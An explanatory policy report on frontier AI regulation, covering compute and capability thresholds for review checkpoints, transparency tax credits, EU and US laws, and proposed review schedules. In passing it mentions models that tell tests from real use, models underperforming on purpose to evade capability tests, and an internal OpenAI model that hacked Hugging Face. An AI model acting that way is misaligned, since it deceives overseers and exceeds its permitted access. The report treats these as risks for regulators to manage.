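# Checkpoints for frontier AI development and rewards for transparent developers

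## What checkpoints and transparency rewards are

Checkpoints and transparency rewards are two tools for regulating frontier developers, the companies that train artificial intelligence (AI) models at or near the highest capability reached so far. A checkpoint is a preset threshold of computing power, measured capability or time at which development or release must pause for review. A transparency reward is any benefit a developer receives only if it discloses specified information about its research or safety practices. The benefit may be a tax credit (an amount subtracted from the tax a company owes), a lower charge, a public contract or lighter supervision.

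A government could adopt either tool alone. They are worth considering together because a reviewer at a checkpoint depends on information held mostly by the company under review, and sharing that information puts the company at a disadvantage.

### How developers make a frontier model, and where a review can go

A frontier model starts as a neural network, which uses adjustable numbers called weights to turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. In the main training run, the developer feeds the network huge amounts of text, images and other data, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce errors in the output. The result depends heavily on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to make the model, which engineers count in floating-point operations (FLOP). Building a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars,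 according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts.

At the end of that run, the network can continue a passage of text but makes a poor assistant, so the developer trains it further on sample answers, human ratings and problems with checkable solutions, such as programming tasks. The same experts found that a growing share of recent progress comes from this post-training and from letting models compute for longer before they answer. A checkpoint based only on the main training run therefore misses part of the growth in capability.

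Employees then start using the model to write code, run experiments and help build its successor. Customers get it later, through an app, a paid connection to the developer's servers, or a file of weights that anyone can download. Once a developer publishes the weights, nobody can recall them. Developers continue to add tools and retrain models after release.

A review could happen at any of these steps. Reviewers have more evidence to examine at later steps, but a refusal then can prevent less.

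| Place of the review | What the reviewer has to go on | What a refusal can still prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Before the main training run | A plan, a compute budget, forecasts from smaller models | The model's existence |
| During training | Partly trained versions to test | Further gains in capability |
| Before internal use | A working model and its test results | Accidents inside the company; use of the model to build its successor |
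| Before release | The model with its safeguards, plus a record of internal use | Public access |
| After release | Incidents, user reports, outside research | Continued access, unless the weights are public |

Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) argued in *Frontier AI Regulation* that regulation has to cover development, release and the period after release, because dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly and released models can spread quickly. US officials have so far acted mainly in the later stages. Fortune (2026) reported two cases that look more like emergency interventions than checkpoints: Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI delayed the full rollout of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers after officials judged its capabilities similar to those of Anthropic's models.

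A regular checkpoint at release can also be weaker than it sounds. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology examined a framework built around a mandatory pre-release evaluation by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that evaluates advanced AI models. CAISI cannot block a release under this framework, and a developer may release its model if CAISI misses its deadline. The institute concluded that the checkpoint constrains developers only to the extent that CAISI has the staff and tools to keep up.

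Internal use is harder for regulators to oversee than public release. Once a model is on the market, they learn about it from users, researchers and competitors whether or not the developer cooperates. They have no such signals for a model that stays inside the company, and according to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026), they cannot independently establish which internal systems exist, what those systems can do or how staff use them. A review timed for release would have come too late to prevent an incident that became public in July 2026, in which an internal OpenAI model hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models.

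### The information gap, and why developers do not close it themselves

A developer knows how large its training runs are, what its private tests found, which experiments failed and how much of its research is now done by AI, while a regulator knows only what the developer publishes or must report by law. Developers were once more open. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, note that OpenAI published details of GPT-3's architecture, training recipe and data in 2020, and that Google published detailed findings in 2022 on how compute, data and model design affect capability. Today, they write, much of the best information stays inside companies, and disclosure rules do not cover most of it.

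The AI Futures Project, in *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), expects regulators to find it very difficult to separate safety research from capability research, partly because the company knows more than they do and partly because most research is a mixture of both.

Promises from developers are not enough either. In 2023, OpenAI pledged to give a safety team 20% of the compute it had secured by then. According to Arbel's *Catalytic Regulation* (2026), the team eventually received 1% to 2%. Outsiders had no routine way to track the shortfall as it developed.

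Disclosure has limits because developers do not fully understand their own models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, and that test results before release do not reliably predict behaviour afterwards. Even if a developer gives a regulator all the information it has, that information will include the developer's mistakes.

Why not simply publish? Arbel, a law professor at the University of Alabama, describes an "appropriability problem": the company that shares a safety technique has paid to develop it, and its competitors then use it free. The decision can be put as an inequality. A developer that cares only about profit will publish a piece of research when

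*b* + *R* ≥ *c* + *L*

where *b* is what the developer itself gains from being open (reputation, recruits, customers' trust), *R* is any reward, *c* is the cost of preparing the material, and *L* is the profit it loses to rivals who use it. The benefit to everybody else appears nowhere. Research that would make every company's models safer can stay private for that reason alone, and *R* is the term a government can most directly change.

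Openness sometimes benefits a company without any added reward. Arbel's example is Volvo, which let competitors use its three-point seat belt in 1959 and became one of the best-known brands in the industry. But he also cites Ford, which gained no competitive edge from its safety campaign three years earlier, so *b* is hard to count on.

*L* depends heavily on the kind of information. Fist and colleagues think that most frontier companies in the US and China already understand the general technical measures of AI progress, so publishing those should shift the balance very little. Publishing a recent breakthrough would shift it more. The AI Futures Project would use *L* to discourage companies from passing off capability research as safety research. It proposes that companies spend a minimum share of their compute on safety research and publish the code and results. A company that included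 capability research in that share would pay for all of it and give the benefit to its competitors.

This creates a trade-off for anyone setting a reward. A payment that covers *L* for any published work also weakens the deterrent against relabelling, which means describing ordinary research as qualifying research to claim a benefit.

### The four parts of a scheme

Any scheme that combines the two tools needs a trigger, a review, a disclosure rule and a reward.

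The trigger is the event that starts a duty. Usually a measured quantity reaches a threshold, such as a set amount of training compute or a set score on a capability evaluation (a test of what a model can do, especially in dangerous fields or in AI research itself). The trigger can also be a date. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025), written for a single, centrally run programme, uses regular intervals, compute thresholds and the detection of worrying capabilities as triggers for reports.

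The review needs an examiner, a standard, a time limit and a set of permitted outcomes. The same 2025 design puts the burden of proof on developers, who must present a safety case before entering the next stage. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that continuing is acceptably safe. Under the framework with the CAISI evaluation, by contrast, delay by the examiner benefits the developer.

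Disclosure rules determine what information a company shares and who receives it: the public, only the regulator, or an outside examiner bound to secrecy. The most important condition of the reward is whether it depends on disclosing or on doing well. If a company loses money by reporting a bad test result, it has a reason not to look for one. Paying for disclosure regardless of the result avoids this problem.

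Developer A, an invented company used here to show scale, has revenue of $20 billion a year and spends $10 billion a year on compute. It spends $400 million on safety research this year, up from $300 million last year, and pays US federal corporate tax at 21%. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) assumes, for a worked scenario, that a developer puts 50% of its compute into capability research, 5% into safety research and 45% into serving customers. Those shares of Developer A's compute bill would be $5 billion, $500 million and $4.5 billion. Gan also reads one real developer's 2026 accounts as showing that at least 73% of its compute spending went to something other than serving paying customers.

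Suppose the law sets a checkpoint at a given score on a test of automated AI research, and Developer A's new model passes that score in March. The company must then keep the model out of its own research for up to 30 days while examiners repeat the tests and read the safety case. It must also give the regulator its full test results. If it chooses to publish a method its safety team has developed for monitoring AI systems, along with the code, it receives a tax credit worth 10% of its safety research spending this year, or $40 million.

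Suppose preparing the code costs $5 million, rivals' use of the method costs Developer A $50 million in profit, and the goodwill is worth $20 million. Without the credit, publishing would cost the company $55 million and gain it $20 million, so it keeps the method to itself. With a $40 million credit, the gain rises to $60 million, so it publishes. The credit takes the full $40 million off the tax bill, whereas a deduction of the same size only lowers taxable income. At a 21% tax rate, the deduction would save $8.4 million, which is too little for the company to publish.

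The same $40 million credit would do almost nothing to persuade the company to accept the stop. If the new model would add 12% to annual revenue, or $2.4 billion, and the review delays its release by a month, Developer A forgoes $200 million in sales. The lost profit would be smaller, since serving customers costs money, but the credit equals only about six days of those sales. On figures like these, the checkpoint has to be legally enforced, though the reward can persuade the company to publish work it would otherwise keep to itself.

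### Where the ideas came from

Checkpoint proposals go back to 2023, when Anderljung and colleagues from AI companies, universities and think tanks proposed that frontier developers register with and report to government. They also discussed licences for releasing models and possibly for developing them. They suggested a very large amount of training compute as an initial test for which models to cover, but said the definition would need refining because better data and algorithms also raise capability. Open Philanthropy, a US grant-making foundation, likewise listed a licence to develop frontier models among its early policy ideas. *Coordinated Pausing*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, proposed a checkpoint triggered by test results, in which developers would pause together if one of them found sufficiently dangerous capabilities in a model.

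On the reward side, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, proposed a tax credit for safety and security research in its *AI Security Tax Incentives Memo* (2025). Organisations that publish and maintain a safety policy would be eligible. Arbel later argued that policymakers in Washington who oppose mandates might still accept credits, which force nobody to slow down.

Slowing down then became a mainstream subject. The Next Web reported in *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* that 1,134 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), on 28 July 2026. Within two days, more than 1,200 had signed. The signatories included Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They wrote that AI companies may be close to automating AI research, that capabilities could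 then advance faster than anyone can understand or control them, and that competition keeps any one company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" for setting the pace.

The request was narrower than many headlines suggested. Mowshowitz, a commentator who endorsed it, stressed in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (2026) that the signatories wanted mechanisms ready for later use and had not called for a slowdown now. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was also supportive and told reporters that his company had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

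By September, Amodei was arguing outright for slower capability gains in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), so that work on preventing harm could keep up. People have been slower to agree on how to do this. In November, Leicht complained in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (2026) that no one knows what pacing means or how to carry it out. Several competing bills are in Congress, and Anthropic has circulated its own draft. As the law firm Baker Botts explains in *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the draft would let the Department of Commerce stop a model only by persuading a federal judge that the model poses a near-term risk of catastrophic harm.

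No published proposal appears to combine staged checkpoints with tax benefits for developers that open up their research. The closest is from Fist and colleagues, who would have government define thresholds at which automated AI research is likely to pose severe risks, then give companies that cross one an incentive to move resources into safer automation or into spreading existing AI faster. That incentive depends on how companies use their resources, and the proposal attaches no tax benefit to openness. Calero (2026), in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, pairs limits on research compute with a tax on deployment that depends on capability, so developers would face a charge rather than receive a benefit. ARI's credit does depend on publication, but it is not tied to a checkpoint at any stage of development.

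## Choosing what triggers a review: compute, capability or company size

Lawmakers have so far mostly chosen training compute as the trigger, because a developer can estimate it before a run begins and an outsider can check the estimate afterwards. But compute is only an indirect measure of danger, which depends on what the finished model can do or how the company that owns it behaves. A regulator can instead test the model or supervise every company above a certain size.

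### Compute thresholds now in law

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model, meaning one that can do a wide range of tasks, poses "systemic risk" if its training uses more than 10²⁵ FLOP, or ten million billion billion operations. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the developer of such a model must evaluate it, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against cyberattack. A developer may have to notify the Commission before training ends if it can foresee that the run will exceed the threshold, according to *EU AI Act unpacked #27*, a commentary by the law firm Freshfields. The Commission can also revise the threshold, or designate a model as posing systemic risk on its own initiative.

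These duties have applied since 2 August 2025. The Commission gained the power to fine companies a year later, and developers have until 2 August 2027 to bring older models into line, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. Amendments that entered into force in July 2026 gave companies more time to comply with other parts of the Act but did not change these duties, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reported that by October the Commission was reviewing replies about safety measures from more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese. The Commission has not named the companies, and its requests for information do not mean it has found a breach.

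California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶ FLOP, and imposes its heavier duties only on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also uses 10²⁶. The Institute for Progress, the think tank where Fist and Khan work, notes that both laws require developers to publish a framework for managing serious risks that covers models used only inside the company.

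The American figure predates both laws. In *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues trace it to President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. It also appeared in SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) found nothing in the research literature to suggest that models become especially dangerous at that threshold. Most of SB 1047's supporters defended the number as a rough way to catch the generation of models after GPT-4.

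Under these laws, crossing the threshold triggers duties to report, test or publish, but none of them requires the training run to stop. Anyone designing a checkpoint can reuse the threshold and the method of counting, but would have to add a requirement to stop training.

### Estimating the compute in a training run

For a language model of the usual kind, the European Commission accepts a short formula:

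*C* ≈ 6 × *P* × *D*

Here *C* is training compute in FLOP, *P* is the number of parameters (mostly the weights), and *D* is the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training text. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per weight per token, with two used to make a prediction and four to work out how to correct the weight.

Suppose Developer A trains a model with 200 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens. The formula gives 6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10¹³) = 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is over the European line and less than a quarter of the American one. The company then uses another 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP on further training, mostly on problems with checkable answers. The total is now 1.04 × 10²⁶ FLOP, just over the American line. If the company could leave out slightly more than 5% of the further training, the model would drop back below that line.

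Honest error could have the same effect. The European Commission allows a 30% margin of error in compute estimates. Under a similar US rule, a company could in good faith report this run as either above or below the threshold.

The example is extreme, with more than three quarters of the compute coming after the main run. When legislators first considered these thresholds, the usual assumption was that this share was about 1%. By mid-2025, industry observers put it at 10% to 20% and many expected it to rise, according to Ball and Ramakrishnan. As the share grows, the result depends more on the counting rule.

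A developer can also calculate training compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by the seconds they run, their top speed and the fraction of that speed they reach. One of the Commission's examples assumes that Nvidia's H100 chip reaches half of its top speed of 989 trillion operations a second. At that rate, 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 56 million chip-hours, so 100,000 chips would finish in a little over three weeks. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, the run would cost about $112 million, or roughly 1% of what Developer A spends on compute in a year. A company this size can now easily afford to cross a threshold meant to mark the next generation of models.

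### What the count leaves out

The best-known gap is distillation, in which a developer trains a cheaper model on the outputs of a stronger one, called the teacher. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, put the direct cost of its V3 model at less than $6 million. Casper, Bailey and Schreier point out in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) that this figure left out the unreported cost of the teacher, R1. They propose counting everything the developer spends on a project, with a few exceptions. The Commission's rules are narrower than this proposal in some respects and wider in others.

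| Activity | European Commission | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Generating private training data, including samples later thrown away | Counted | Counted |
| Training a teacher for distillation | Not counted | Counted |
| Failed experiments and abandoned versions | Exploratory research and failed data experiments not counted | Counted |
| Building on another developer's free, open model | Counted if its weights go into the new model | Not counted |
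| Work that only reduces risk | Tests not counted; safety training counted | Not counted, if the developer can justify the claim |

The biggest difference is whether the count includes the compute used to train a teacher model. Suppose Developer A trains a teacher with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, keeps it in-house, and uses another 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to distil a smaller model for sale. The Commission's count leaves out the teacher's training, so the smaller model is at half the European threshold. The broader count includes it, which brings the total to 2.05 × 10²⁶ FLOP, more than twenty times the threshold.

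Casper and colleagues exempt open models because their true cost is often impossible to trace and anyone can download them. They suggest still counting a model that the same developer released in roughly the previous six months. Otherwise a company could publish a half-finished model, resume work on it and restart the count from zero.

They also want separate thresholds for money and compute. Text written by people is expensive but uses no compute, while machine-generated text is cheap but uses a lot, so a company facing only one threshold could avoid it by switching from one kind of text to the other. Developers would have to file an itemised report justifying each estimate and exemption, and regulators would revise the rules as often as every quarter. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has recommended a looser standard that leaves out discarded versions.

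The exemption for safety work is sensible because without it a company might skip a safety test to stay below a limit. But like a tax credit, it tempts companies to relabel other research as safety work. A scheme with both a compute threshold and a credit should use one set of accounts for both, so that examiners need to check a disputed project only once.

In the EU, a company that modifies someone else's model generally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*. For a model that took 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, that threshold is another 10²⁵ FLOP. Yet Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) reports that institutions have quickly changed what a model can do with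 a modest dataset and far less compute.

### Whether compute still tracks capability

Measuring compute more accurately does not help if compute is the wrong trigger for a review. Ball and Ramakrishnan base much of their case on o1, a model OpenAI released in September 2024. OpenAI trained o1 to reason before answering, rather than relying on the much larger training run that many people had expected to produce its next advance. o1 beat other leading models in mathematics and programming. A far smaller version, o1-mini, also outperformed many of them and almost certainly used less than 10²⁶ FLOP.

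A threshold on training compute also misses the extra compute that models like o1 use before they answer, and what dozens of small models can do by working together.

If AI systems take over more AI research, the link could weaken further. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a model above the threshold that helps discover a more efficient design, which the developer then uses to train a successor below it. A law could extend its duties to the successor, but someone would have to decide how much of the discovery came from the model rather than the staff.

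Compute thresholds can also cover too many models. *Neu*, a German trade article in Digital Magazin, cites an Austrian regulator's estimate that Meta's Llama 3 405B took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, nearly four times the European threshold. Anyone has been able to download that model since 2024. As chips get cheaper, more and more models far from the frontier will exceed a fixed threshold.

Pistillo and colleagues accept most of this. They argue that compute should work as a filter, with models above a threshold getting closer scrutiny to determine whether they are dangerous. Compute suits this limited role because every developer needs it to train a model, and a high threshold exempts universities and small companies. They also want a built-in way to update the threshold.

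This is a good answer to the complaint that the threshold catches too many models, since the developer of a harmless model above it only has to run a round of tests. It works less well for a dangerous model below the threshold, because no one is obliged to test it. The EU can partly remedy this through the Commission's power to designate models, but Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, doubts how much that power will help. He expects the Commission to rely on the compute figure more than the word "presumption" implies, because it has few staff and can at least use the figure to decide where to look.

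Compute is clearly the best trigger for a review before the main training run, because there is no model to test yet and company size is a poor guide to the particular run. The case for compute is weaker at later checkpoints, when examiners can test the model.

### Measuring capability directly

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions or tasks. Any single one makes a poor trigger, because developers can train for it and models soon find it easy. Composite scores spread the risk over many benchmarks. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, is built on a curve of this form:

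*score* = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*s*(*M* − *B*)))

*M* is the model's capability, *B* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *s* is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. Epoch estimates all three together from many models' results. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%.

The formula also shows why a benchmark stops distinguishing between models as they improve. The expected score is 99.3% when *s*(*M* − *B*) is 5 and 99.9% when it is 7. The second model is clearly more capable, but a handful of faulty questions would hide the difference. The index therefore needs harder benchmarks to be added regularly. It also measures general ability, so a regulator would still have to decide which index value signals danger.

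Task length is easier to interpret. METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models, estimates how long skilled people take to do a set of mostly software tasks, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. This is the model's time horizon, and the Institute for Progress cites a doubling time of roughly seven months for it. If the law set a trigger at 40 hours and the best model had reached 10 hours, the regulator would have about 14 months to prepare, or eight if the doubling time had shortened to four months.

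But a test cannot measure much beyond its longest tasks. By May 2026 METR considered readings above 16 hours unreliable with the tasks it had, so no regulator could have applied a 40-hour trigger that spring.

Measures of the speed of progress have problems too. The Institute for Progress reports that Anthropic's benchmarking suggested its Mythos models had started a steeper trend in capability, while Epoch's independent benchmarking showed no recent acceleration as of August 2026. If a law had required a review whenever progress sped up, the regulator's decision would have depended on whose figures it used.

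According to Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission publishes guidelines on general-purpose AI obligations*, the AI Act defines "high-impact capabilities" as those that match or exceed what the most advanced models have shown. Because this definition is relative rather than a fixed score, it keeps up with the technology. On its own, though, it would release a model from scrutiny once better ones appeared, even if the older model remained just as dangerous.

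Ball and Ramakrishnan's more basic objection is that capability triggers, like rewards that depend on good test results, give a company a reason not to look for bad ones. Even for a company that does look, a half-trained model's abilities can be hard to determine. The remedy for the incentive problem is to make testing compulsory at set points and have outside examiners run or repeat the tests, but that does not solve the problem of a model that underperforms on purpose.

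### Thresholds for automated AI research

The Institute for Progress wants thresholds for automated AI research because such research could make every other danger arrive sooner while reducing human oversight. Anthropic's Claude Mythos was markedly better at hacking than earlier frontier models. In the institute's most worrying scenario, jumps of that size happen weekly or daily, and a government that waited for the first one before drafting rules would be too late.

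Thresholds might also help people who disagree about the future agree on a policy. Someone who thinks automated research will never speed up progress much gives up little by accepting a limit that applies only if it does.

The institute proposes that CAISI draft guidelines with developers, chip companies and independent testers. The guidelines would cover what level of risk is unacceptable, what a developer must do on reaching it, and how much human oversight automated research needs. The institute does not claim that present levels of automation justify carrying out such a plan. It also does not propose a numerical threshold, which is the hardest part of the design.

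The AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced in Congress in June 2026, would require a report when an internal model has shown that it can, unprompted, "materially accelerate or automate" AI research. The word "materially" would need a definition, and there is little evidence on which to base one. *When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, concludes that existing benchmarks and other evidence are not enough to measure or forecast the automation of AI research.

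Anthropic gave its models and two human researchers a similar amount of time, five to seven days, to work on an open problem in AI safety. The models improved performance by 97% and the people by 23%, according to the Institute for Progress. This large gap on one project does not measure how much faster the whole company would develop its next model, because that also depends on chip supply and on choosing the right projects.

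METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked 8 specialists in AI forecasting and 10 "superforecasters", people with strong records of prediction, to estimate the consequences of several hypothetical test scores. METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025) presents this as a pilot, and 18 people's estimates are a weak basis for a legal limit. But a regulator would need a study like this, because a test score alone doesn't show how dangerous a model is.

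A better trigger may be a measure of what the company does. The Institute for Progress wants companies to share, among other figures, how often people review the AI's work and what share of research compute goes to experiments designed by AI rather than people. A checkpoint could apply, for example, when AI-designed experiments used more than half of that compute. Examiners could check this against company records without relying on a benchmark, but they would need a firm rule for experiments that people and AI designed together.

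### Regulating the company

Ball, who later advised the White House on AI, and Ramakrishnan, who teaches law at Yale, would base the trigger on a company's spending. Their sample text covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the past year, or plans to in the current one. They offer the figure only as an illustration. Developer A's compute for capability research, at about $5 billion, would alone be about five times that threshold.

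Supporters of regulating the company rather than each model compare AI developers to banks. A pill does not normally become riskier after it leaves the factory, so regulators can approve drugs one at a time. A safe financial product can suddenly become dangerous if the bank behind it fails in its duties, which is why regulators supervise the bank. The safety of an AI model also depends on the company behind it, because the developer keeps changing the model and the software around it and relies on its staff and security to keep them safe.

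Some dangers also have little to do with any one model. A spy could steal a powerful training method, or an employee could sabotage the company's safety systems. Two models that are each safe alone could be dangerous together if one is a skilled autonomous agent and the other can explain how to make a biological weapon.

Regulating companies also removes the need to define a new model, which is awkward when developers constantly adjust and combine old ones. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that companies regularly report any major new abilities they find, and also report any decision likely to greatly increase capability or add serious risk, whether they call the result a new model or an update.

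A company could split itself into several smaller ones to stay under the limit. The authors think courts could deal with this, as they already do in banking and employment law, especially since so few companies are at the frontier. But they admit they have no very good answer for dangerous models built by companies behind the frontier.

Another limitation of using company size is that it determines which developers are supervised but not when they must stop for a checkpoint. Developer A would cross the $1 billion line once and stay above it for years, so its regulator would still need a particular run, test result or date at which to hold a review.

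### Combining two triggers

The four invented cases below show what happens when each trigger works alone. The count leaves out teachers, as the Commission's does.

| Model | Over 10²⁶ FLOP? | Developer spends over $1 billion a year on AI research? | Reaches the dangerous score on a test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer A's flagship, 1.04 × 10²⁶ FLOP | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Small model that Developer A distils from it, 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP | No | Yes | Yes |
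| Efficient model from a start-up that spends $200 million, 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP | No | No | Yes |
| Inefficient model from a company that spends $600 million, 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP | Yes | No | No |

A law that applied only when a model was above the compute threshold and its developer was above the spending threshold would cover only the flagship. California uses roughly this test to decide who faces its heavier duties, with revenue in place of research spending. This approach keeps the burden on small companies low, but it leaves out the distilled model.

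If crossing either line were enough to require a test, examiners would test three models instead of one, leaving out only the start-up's. They would stop Developer A's two models and clear the inefficient one, whose developer would lose some time.

This second arrangement is better for a scheme of checkpoints, with the capability test deciding the outcome. A trigger based on company size would put Developer A under standing supervision and require it to test everything it builds, however small. A trigger based on planned compute would give examiners notice of a large run, so they could prepare the tests before training began. The developer would have to stop only if a model reached the dangerous score or the developer refused the test.

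The start-up's model remains hard to cover. Lowering the compute threshold to the EU's 10²⁵ FLOP would catch it, but examiners would then also have to test models like Llama 3. If the threshold stays where it is, the regulator would have to designate the model individually, which it can do only after someone has noticed the model's capabilities.

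## Setting the schedule and deciding what happens at each review

A trigger determines which models a regulator reviews. The law must also specify when each review takes place, who judges the evidence, and what the developer may do while it waits. It also has to establish whether a model may proceed if the reviewer misses the deadline, because that rule can determine whether the checkpoint ever stops a model.

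### A yearly calendar for the whole industry

*Rolling Thresholds for AGI Scaling Regulation*, a proposal posted online for discussion, would put every frontier developer on the same schedule. Each developer first registers a plan with the regulator, describing how it expects its model to behave and what would make it halt the training run. On 1 January the regulator raises the limit on the size of a run, and the registered runs can begin. The regulator treats all models submitted by 30 June as if they arrived on the same day, then spends six months testing them. On 31 December it approves for sale every model that behaved as predicted and showed no sign of deception or other unsafe behaviour.

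The tests would change continually, and the regulator might keep some secret. Competitors could also get limited access to each other's models to look for faults. A company that had fixed a problem in its own model would then have a reason to expose the same problem in a rival's.

The shared approval date removes the reward for finishing first. Suppose Developer A can finish a model on 31 March, or on 30 April if it spends another month on safety tests, and the model would bring in $200 million a month. If the company could release the model as soon as it was finished, the extra month would cost it $200 million in sales, plus any customers it lost to a faster rival. Under the calendar, the model goes on sale on 31 December either way, so the company loses no sales by running the tests.

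The regulator takes models submitted after 30 June in order of arrival, so a company running late in June has a strong reason to skip a test, and companies that miss the date are racing each other again. The calendar is also expensive for a company whose safe model is ready early. If Developer A finishes on 31 March, it postpones nine months of sales, worth $1.8 billion, although its rivals also have to wait and can't take its customers.

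After approval, safety researchers have a year to study the new models and build tests for the next size up. If no model of the new size passes, the regulator postpones the next increase until one does. Companies can train models two or three generations old without oversight, so if the regulator wrongly rejects a model, its developer faces a delay rather than a permanent ban. The regulator has no say in how customers use an approved model.

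All of this assumes that tests designed for one generation of models will also work on the next. If a model gains an ability that nobody thought to test for, the regulator could approve the model on schedule without detecting that ability.

The calendar also restricts sales more tightly than research. A developer that finishes training in February could use the model internally for ten months before approval. One reader of the proposal worried that a company could use better algorithms to get far more from the permitted compute, then keep the result for itself and never submit it. The author conceded that the plan does not regulate algorithms, and replied that regulators can count compute and run established tests but probably cannot recognise an important new algorithm.

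Reviews can also be tied to technical progress. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* recommends combining regular reports, perhaps quarterly, with an extra report each time "effective compute" (training compute adjusted for better algorithms) grows by a set multiple. When the paper came out in September 2025, OpenAI's policy called for tests at every doubling, Anthropic's at every fourfold increase and Google DeepMind's at every sixfold increase. If effective compute grew fivefold a year, those tests would come about every 5, 10 and 13 months. Faster growth would make the tests more frequent, whereas with yearly reviews it would mean a larger increase in effective compute between one review and the next.

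### Approval at each stage, as for aircraft

*Certified Safe* (2024) would give each model its own timetable, based on how the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies new aircraft designs. The process would cover any model a developer plans to train with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. A federal agency would appoint a board of its own inspectors and independent experts, and the developer would need the agency's approval to move from planning to training, from training to final testing, and from testing to release.

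To get permission to train, the developer describes the model, its data, the planned compute and the security of its data centres. It also predicts how well the partly trained model will score on tests at set points during the run, with a tolerance range for each prediction.

These predictions help with the problem, described in the previous section, that a half-trained model's abilities are hard to judge. Suppose Developer A predicts that its model will score 40% to 50% on a test of automated AI research halfway through training, and it scores 65%. A model with that score may not be dangerous, but the wrong prediction shows that the company does not understand how fast the model is improving, and the board can respond before training continues. Usually the developer would revise its later predictions and perhaps tighten security. In an extreme case, such as a model that already matches the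 best in the world a third of the way through training, the board could halt the run.

Developers have a reason to predict accurately. If they overestimate, they must pay for safety and security measures they don't need, and if they underestimate, they risk having to stop in the middle of training.

While the model trains, the agency writes a list of requirements for release, and the developer plans an experiment to demonstrate each one. The equivalent lists for aircraft are very specific. Emergency lights, for example, need enough power to run for at least ten minutes after an emergency landing. The Airbus A380 had to meet 32 special conditions on top of the standard ones.

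The developer then runs the experiments. The agency has full access to the model, repeats a sample of the experiments, and can add its own. If the model passes, the developer receives a certificate that lists the permitted uses and makes any other use illegal. If it fails a requirement, the developer can supply more evidence, change the model and repeat many of the tests, or apply for a narrower use. The agency continues to inspect the company after release and can fine it or withdraw the certificate.

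Aircraft engineers know what has to work after a crash landing, but nobody can yet write a comparable list of requirements for a frontier model. *Certified Safe* places this problem in the most serious category of obstacles to its own scheme, along with proving that a model meets the requirements and preventing companies from secretly using unapproved models in-house.

Delay is another obstacle in that category. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) took a median of 32.5 months to review a new drug in 1980 and 11 months in 2022. Even 11 months would be very long in an industry where, according to *Certified Safe*, no company's lead lasts more than a year. AI reviews should be faster than drug reviews, because the agency can do much of the preparation during training and most experiments on a model take far less time than a clinical trial.

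### A review that cannot stop a release

OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) proposes the framework described earlier, in which CAISI must test a model before release but cannot block it. CAISI would assess the model's capabilities, its safeguards and the remaining risk, then recommend changes. The developer would make the final decision and publish the findings and its response. The requirement would start only once CAISI had enough staff and expertise.

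A bad result would therefore do some damage to the developer's reputation, and might count against it in court later, since the framework preserves liability for severe harms. The Institute for Security and Technology considers this workable for most purposes and sees some value in not having a single government censor between a company and the public. Mowshowitz wrote in *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint* that the blueprint went well beyond his expectations, but that the details of implementation would matter a lot.

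The institute thinks the design fails for the worst dangers. Publishing a warning does not prevent the release that CAISI warned against, and no lawsuit can undo a catastrophe. The design also fits poorly with OpenAI's own argument, in *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, that federal testing should help prevent harm rather than rely mainly on accountability afterwards.

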